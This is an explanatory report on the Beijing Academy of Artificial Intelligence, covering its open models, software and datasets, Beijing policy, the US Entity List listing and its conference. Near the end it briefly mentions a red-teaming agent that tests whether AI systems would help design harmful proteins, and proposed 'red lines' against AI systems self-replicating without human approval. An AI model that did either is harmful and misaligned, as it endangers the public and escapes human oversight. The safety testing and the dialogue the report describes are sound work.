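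In June 2024 Liu was ModelBest's chief scientist while still a tenured associate professor at Tsinghua (TechNode, *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model*, 2024). Wudao and the start-ups are therefore linked partly by people who took on company roles in addition to their existing university and BAAI posts.

Huang Tiejun regards such companies as a by-product of BAAI's work. Peking University's *Huang Tiejun* (2025) summarises an interview in which Huang said the academy's task was "0-to-1" innovation, meaning the first step into something new, and called BAAI the "first stop" for AI talent in Beijing. Huang also said that science needs flashes of genius, while technology needs material resources and repeated trial and error.

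By that definition Wudao was at least as much technology as science, since it depended on huge amounts of computing. BAAI's leaders also expected commercial use from early on, though companies may have been a by-product for BAAI. In 2021 Huang told Du that only the biggest and best-performing models would eventually become commercial products. BAAI was then planning to bring its models together on a platform that it might commercialise.

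## What does BAAI release openly now, and what is its annual conference for?

Since Wudao, BAAI has largely stopped competing to build the biggest language model. It now concentrates on software, datasets, small specialised models, and models that handle pictures and video, all for other developers to use. By March 2025 it had released about 200 models and nearly 100 datasets by its own count, as reported in Cheng (2025), *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*.

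BAAI calls these releases open source, a term used loosely in AI to mean mainly "open weights", according to People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). The developer publishes the model's parameters so that others can run and adapt it, but may keep the training data and code private. BAAI sometimes releases more. For Bunny, a series of small models that process pictures and text, it published the weights, training code and training data, according to Synced.

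### Software for many kinds of chip

BAAI's first major software release was FlagAI, a toolkit for training and running large models. Its code is under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. By mid-2022 FlagAI was an entry-level project of the Linux Foundation, an American non-profit that hosts open-source software. In February 2023 BAAI launched FlagOpen, a wider collection of algorithms, data, tools and tests. More than 30 universities and research institutes had joined by then, according to Cheng (2023), *China to launch large-scale model systems amid ChatGPT boom*.

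FlagOS, which BAAI introduced in June 2024, helps models run on different makers' chips. A large model repeats a limited set of basic calculations, called operators, many times. Each chip maker tunes these operators to its own hardware, so a model written for Nvidia's chips may not run on a Chinese chip until someone rewrites the operators. Writing 600 operators separately for 32 chips would take 19,200 pieces of code.

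BAAI solves this by writing each operator once in Triton, an open-source programming language, and letting a compiler translate it for each chip. ChinaZ's *智源发布FlagAttention算子集 适配多种大模型训练芯片* (2023) describes an early library with two operators, which ran on Nvidia chips, and BAAI planned to work with other chip makers later. By June 2026, FlagOS 2.1 had more than 600 operators and supported 32 chips from 18 makers, according to the Chinese technology site ITBear.

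ITBear's figures appear to come from BAAI's launch. They don't include speeds, which matter because a chip that runs a model at half the usual speed costs about twice as much to use. The figures show that FlagOS supports many chips, but not that companies rely on it.

### Language models and BGE

In June 2023 BAAI released Aquila, a family of language models for Chinese and English. It published the code under Apache 2.0 but the weights under its own licence. A year later it released AquilaMed, a medical version, along with the data used to tune it.

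BAAI also worked with the state-owned operator China Telecom on Tele-FLM, a series of language models with 52 billion, 102 billion and 1 trillion parameters. The partners used 112 servers with Nvidia A800 chips and finished in four months. They published the 52-billion-parameter model with details of its training and promised to release the largest later.

BAAI's most widely used release is probably BGE, a series of text-embedding models that began in August 2023. These models turn each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A search for "renewing a passport" can therefore find a page about "extending travel documents", although the two phrases share no words.

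Companies often combine such a model with a chatbot. The embedding model converts every passage in a company's files into numbers, which the system stores. When a user asks a question, the model converts that too, and the system picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The chatbot then answers using those passages, which makes it less likely to invent facts.

BAAI published BGE's weights and code under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use. Synced reported that by June 2024 BGE had more downloads than any other Chinese AI model, and that cloud services from Tencent, Huawei, Alibaba, ByteDance, Microsoft and Amazon offered it. The article closely follows BAAI's own presentation, but adoption by cloud companies is better evidence of use than a download count, because they had many alternatives.

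BAAI reported 47.55 million model downloads in June 2024 and more than 600 million in March 2025, nearly 13 times as many. Many of these downloads are probably automatic, since a server may download a small model again each time it restarts. Jiang compared the 2024 figure with 1.2 million downloads for Meta's Llama 3. The comparison favors BAAI because it counts all of BAAI's models but only one Meta series, which was then about two months old.

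### From Emu to "world models"

The Emu series handles text, pictures and video in one model. Emu3 converts pictures and video into codes, much as CogView did with pictures, and learns to predict the next item in a sequence that can mix codes and words. It can therefore describe a picture, draw one or continue a video. When BAAI announced Emu3 in June 2024, many companies still used separate models for these tasks.

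BAAI promised to open Emu3 gradually, after safety evaluations, and released its weights and code later that year under Apache 2.0. It followed with Emu3.5 in 2025, and research from the series appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, according to China Securities Journal's *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期* (2026).

BAAI now wants to build a "world model", which predicts what will happen next in a physical scene, such as a cup falling off a table. In June 2026 it presented Physis-v0.1, which compresses video, depth, 3D shape and touch into one description of a scene and predicts how that description will change. Wang Zhongyuan, BAAI's president, told the newspaper that the field was at an early stage and short of real-world data. Wang said BAAI would share its thinking and progress on Physis, which is a weaker commitment than promising to publish the model's weights.

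### Datasets

Open data is the oldest part of BAAI's open work. In 2019, BAAI planned to build 15 datasets within three years. By June 2024 it offered 57, with nearly 90,000 downloads in total, or about 1,600 each on average. Models are downloaded far more often, but a dataset can matter a lot if even one developer uses it to train a popular model.

BAAI's IndustryCorpus holds 3.4 terabytes of text from 18 industries, with 1 terabyte in Chinese and the rest in English. Infinity-Instruct, a set of example instructions and answers for tuning chatbots, started with 3 million entries in both languages.

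The best-known Chinese collection is Chinese Corpora Internet (CCI), a set of web texts for training language models. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (2025) lists the release of CCI 4.0 among the city's own achievements, without crediting BAAI. It also counts Emu as a Beijing success. The city clearly values this work, but claiming credit for it is not evidence that the city ordered it.

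### Why did BAAI change course?

BAAI's leaders say they planned to be open from the start. According to Beijing Daily, the Wudao team decided in October 2020 to share its results, before open release became common for large models. Huang Tiejun told the newspaper that AI affects so many fields that it needs openness to produce more innovation. This account is retrospective, but the code and weights that Wudao researchers published in 2021 support it.

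Huang also objected to a single company controlling a shared technology. At FlagOpen's launch, he contrasted Google's Android with a system "developed by everyone in the open source community", and said BAAI wanted to build an equivalent of Linux, the free operating system that runs most of the world's servers, for large models.

The national government encouraged this direction before the city published its 2023 plans. FlagOpen belonged to a science ministry project that had supported open-source platforms since 2021, as Cheng reported at the launch. At a forum on open AI in May 2023, where Huang also spoke, a ministry official, Mei Jianping, said that China was well behind the world's best in basic algorithms, key software and hardware, and the developer community around them (*补齐短板 打造人工智能开源生态*, 2023, also from China Securities Journal).

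Competition explains BAAI's choice of projects better than it explains BAAI's decision to be open. BAAI released FlagAI before ChatGPT set off the rush into large models in late 2022, so that rush can't have caused the release. But companies have since made it hard for a non-profit to stand out with a general language model. In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI published the weights of its 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, and Alibaba said it would do the same for a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Moonshot followed with the even larger Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

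Companies already give away models like these, so another one from BAAI would add little. Its money is better spent on software that works on every maker's chips, which chip makers have little reason to build because it would help their customers switch to rivals. BAAI says it can build shared infrastructure because it is neutral and non-profit.

### What the city's plans ask of BAAI

The city's plans from 2023 onwards can't have started the change either, because FlagAI was already a Linux Foundation project by then. But the city's interest in openness is older. In 2018 Xu Qiang, then head of the Commission, set out tasks that included an open platform for algorithms, data and computing. A year later he helped unveil BAAI's new centre for open data, Huanqiu reported. The later plans could at most reinforce work that BAAI had begun with the city's approval.

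In February 2023 Beijing's economy and information technology bureau promised to help "leading enterprises" build a rival to ChatGPT and an open-source framework, according to TechNode's *Beijing city government announces plan to support AI development* (2023). The bureau offered this support to companies, not to BAAI. FlagOpen came out two weeks later, too soon for the announcement to have caused it.

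The city's main AI plan for 2023 to 2025 followed on 30 May (Beijing Municipal Government, *Implementation Plan for Accelerating Development of a Globally Influential Artificial Intelligence Innovation Hub*, 2023). The Beijing Municipal Science & Technology Commission's draft of it gives BAAI no task by name. It refers to the academy only indirectly, by listing the Zhiyuan Scholars scheme among the talent programmes the city should continue. This makes it more likely that the city funds the scholars, since the Commission treats the scheme as part of its own policy.

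Several unassigned tasks in the draft fit BAAI well. The city wanted an open platform for large-model algorithms and tools, and software that works with many Chinese chips. It also wanted model developers to try those chips. The Beijing Municipal Government's English summary of the final plan still includes the open platform and a promise of continued support for new-type institutions. It doesn't name BAAI, though a summary could easily leave out names.

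In a separate set of measures for general-purpose AI, the Beijing Municipal Government (2023) called for Chinese training texts, open services for testing models and better compatibility between software and chips. BAAI works on all three. The city may have guided this work, or officials may have written down what BAAI and other Beijing institutes were already doing.

The Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform's *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+" (2024-2025)* (2024) concentrates on applying AI in fields such as robotics, schools and hospitals, and doesn't mention BAAI. It encourages open-source foundation models with many parameters and offers up to 50 million yuan for a major project. Teams have to compete for that money, and the plan directs the competition at AI companies, software companies and the industries that use their products. BAAI might join such a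 team, but the plan is poorly suited to providing a research institute's core support.

Newer policies continue in the same direction. The Commission helped issue a 2025–2027 plan for AI in science that aims for an open-source ecosystem, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Beijing Releases Policy for AI-powered Research* (2025). Draft measures for Zhongguancun Science City, in Haidian, would refund up to half of what large-model companies spend on Chinese computing power, normally capped at 20 million yuan a year per company. The refunds would give more developers a reason to use software like FlagOS, even if BAAI received none of the money. In January 2026 the city announced another AI plan, with nine programmes and a target of more than 1 trillion yuan for its core AI industry within two years, as Wang (2026) reported in China City News.

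### The US Entity List

On 25 March 2025 the US Commerce Department put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts exports to organisations the government considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. BAAI was one of 80 additions that day, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025).

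The stated reason was that BAAI and Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology had acquired, or tried to acquire, American goods to support China's military modernisation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) adds that the two had "developed large artificial intelligence (AI) models and advanced computing chips for defense purposes". It doesn't specify which of them did what, name a model or a chip, or give evidence. Their listed addresses include neighbouring units on the same floor of a building in Haidian, which may be why it treats them together.

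Suppliers now need a licence to send BAAI any item covered by US export rules, and officials will normally refuse. The restriction also covers some goods made abroad with American technology, which matters for advanced chips. It doesn't stop anyone from downloading BAAI's models.

BAAI called the listing a "wrong decision without any factual basis" and asked the US to withdraw it, according to MLex's *China's AI institute BAAI opposes US entity list inclusion* (2025). It described itself as a private non-profit and pointed out that its research is public. Public research is a weak defence against this charge, because a military can use an openly published model as easily as anyone else. The US government published too little for outsiders to judge whether BAAI had worked for the military.

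The listing has had little visible effect. BAAI has kept releasing models, and prominent foreign scientists still speak at its conference. BAAI and its partner trained Tele-FLM on Nvidia chips, so the most likely harm is that losing legal access to new ones could make research slower or more expensive. The listing also gives BAAI a stronger reason to make FlagOS work well on Chinese chips, which it was already trying to do.

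### The conference

BAAI held its first conference on 31 October and 1 November 2019 and described it as an AI event for insiders. Huang said the aim was calm, deep discussion at a time of excitement about AI. More than 1,500 researchers attended, and nine forums covered subjects from mathematics to self-driving cars. Huanqiu called the event an academic "calling card" for Beijing, so it was meant to promote the city from the start. The conference also hosted the final of a medical AI contest run by the city's hospital authority, with 85 entries from 22 municipal hospitals.

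The conference soon became BAAI's main venue for announcements. Wudao 2.0 appeared there in 2021, Aquila in 2023, and Emu3 and FlagOS in 2024. In 2025 BAAI introduced Wujie, the series that now includes Emu3.5 and Physis.

The eighth edition, on 12 and 13 June 2026, had more than 200 experts, 40 company founders and executives, and 25 seminars. China.org.cn's *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference* (2026) puts total registrations since 2019 at more than 600,000. BAAI used the event to present four AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision:

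- BAAI Cardiac Agent helps doctors to diagnose heart disease from magnetic resonance scans. BAAI developed it with Beijing's Anzhen Hospital.
- AREX assists scientists with reading papers, designing experiments and writing up results.
- SoulAgent is a personal assistant. At the conference, visitors could use it to talk to digital versions of BAAI's experts.
- The fourth agent plays the part of an attacker to find out whether AI systems would help someone design harmful proteins.

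ITBear reports that the heart agent achieved an AUC above 0.93. Given one patient with a condition and one without, an agent with that score would rank the patient with the condition as more likely to have it at least 93% of the time. Wang said the agent matched the hospital's top specialists. Neither claim comes with the number of patients or a comparison at other hospitals, where scanners and patients may differ. The launch reports also don't mention any release of the agents' code or weights, so the agents shouldn't count as open-source releases yet.

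Yin Yong spoke at the conference as Beijing's vice-mayor in 2019 and as mayor in 2025, and officials from the Commission, the economy bureau and two districts attended the first edition. In 2025 Yin promised to encourage companies to develop open-source models and to make Beijing a global centre for open-source sharing, according to the Beijing Municipal Government. Premier Li Qiang visited BAAI in March 2024.

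A mayor's time is scarce, so these appearances are good evidence that BAAI matters to the city, but almost no evidence that the city controls it. Yin would have had good reason to attend whether the city chose BAAI's projects or simply paid some of its bills, and the 2025 speech set out policy for Beijing's whole AI sector without giving BAAI a task. Xu's part in opening the data centre in 2019 is a little more informative because it connects the Commission to a particular BAAI project, though unveiling a plaque doesn't show who proposed the centre.

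### Safety at the conference and beyond

The first conference included a forum on AI ethics, safety and governance, with speakers from Yale, Cambridge and Delft. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, appeared by video link at a forum on AI safety and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). Safety was again a theme in 2026, when Whitfield Diffie, a pioneer of modern cryptography, discussed AI and security with a BAAI researcher.

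BAAI's most important safety event took place outside the conference. In March 2024 it co-hosted a meeting of Chinese and foreign scientists in Beijing with the Safe AI Forum, a Western non-profit, as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval and helping people to build weapons of mass destruction. The red lines had no legal force. A year later, BAAI cited its part in international safety dialogues when it protested against the Entity List decision.
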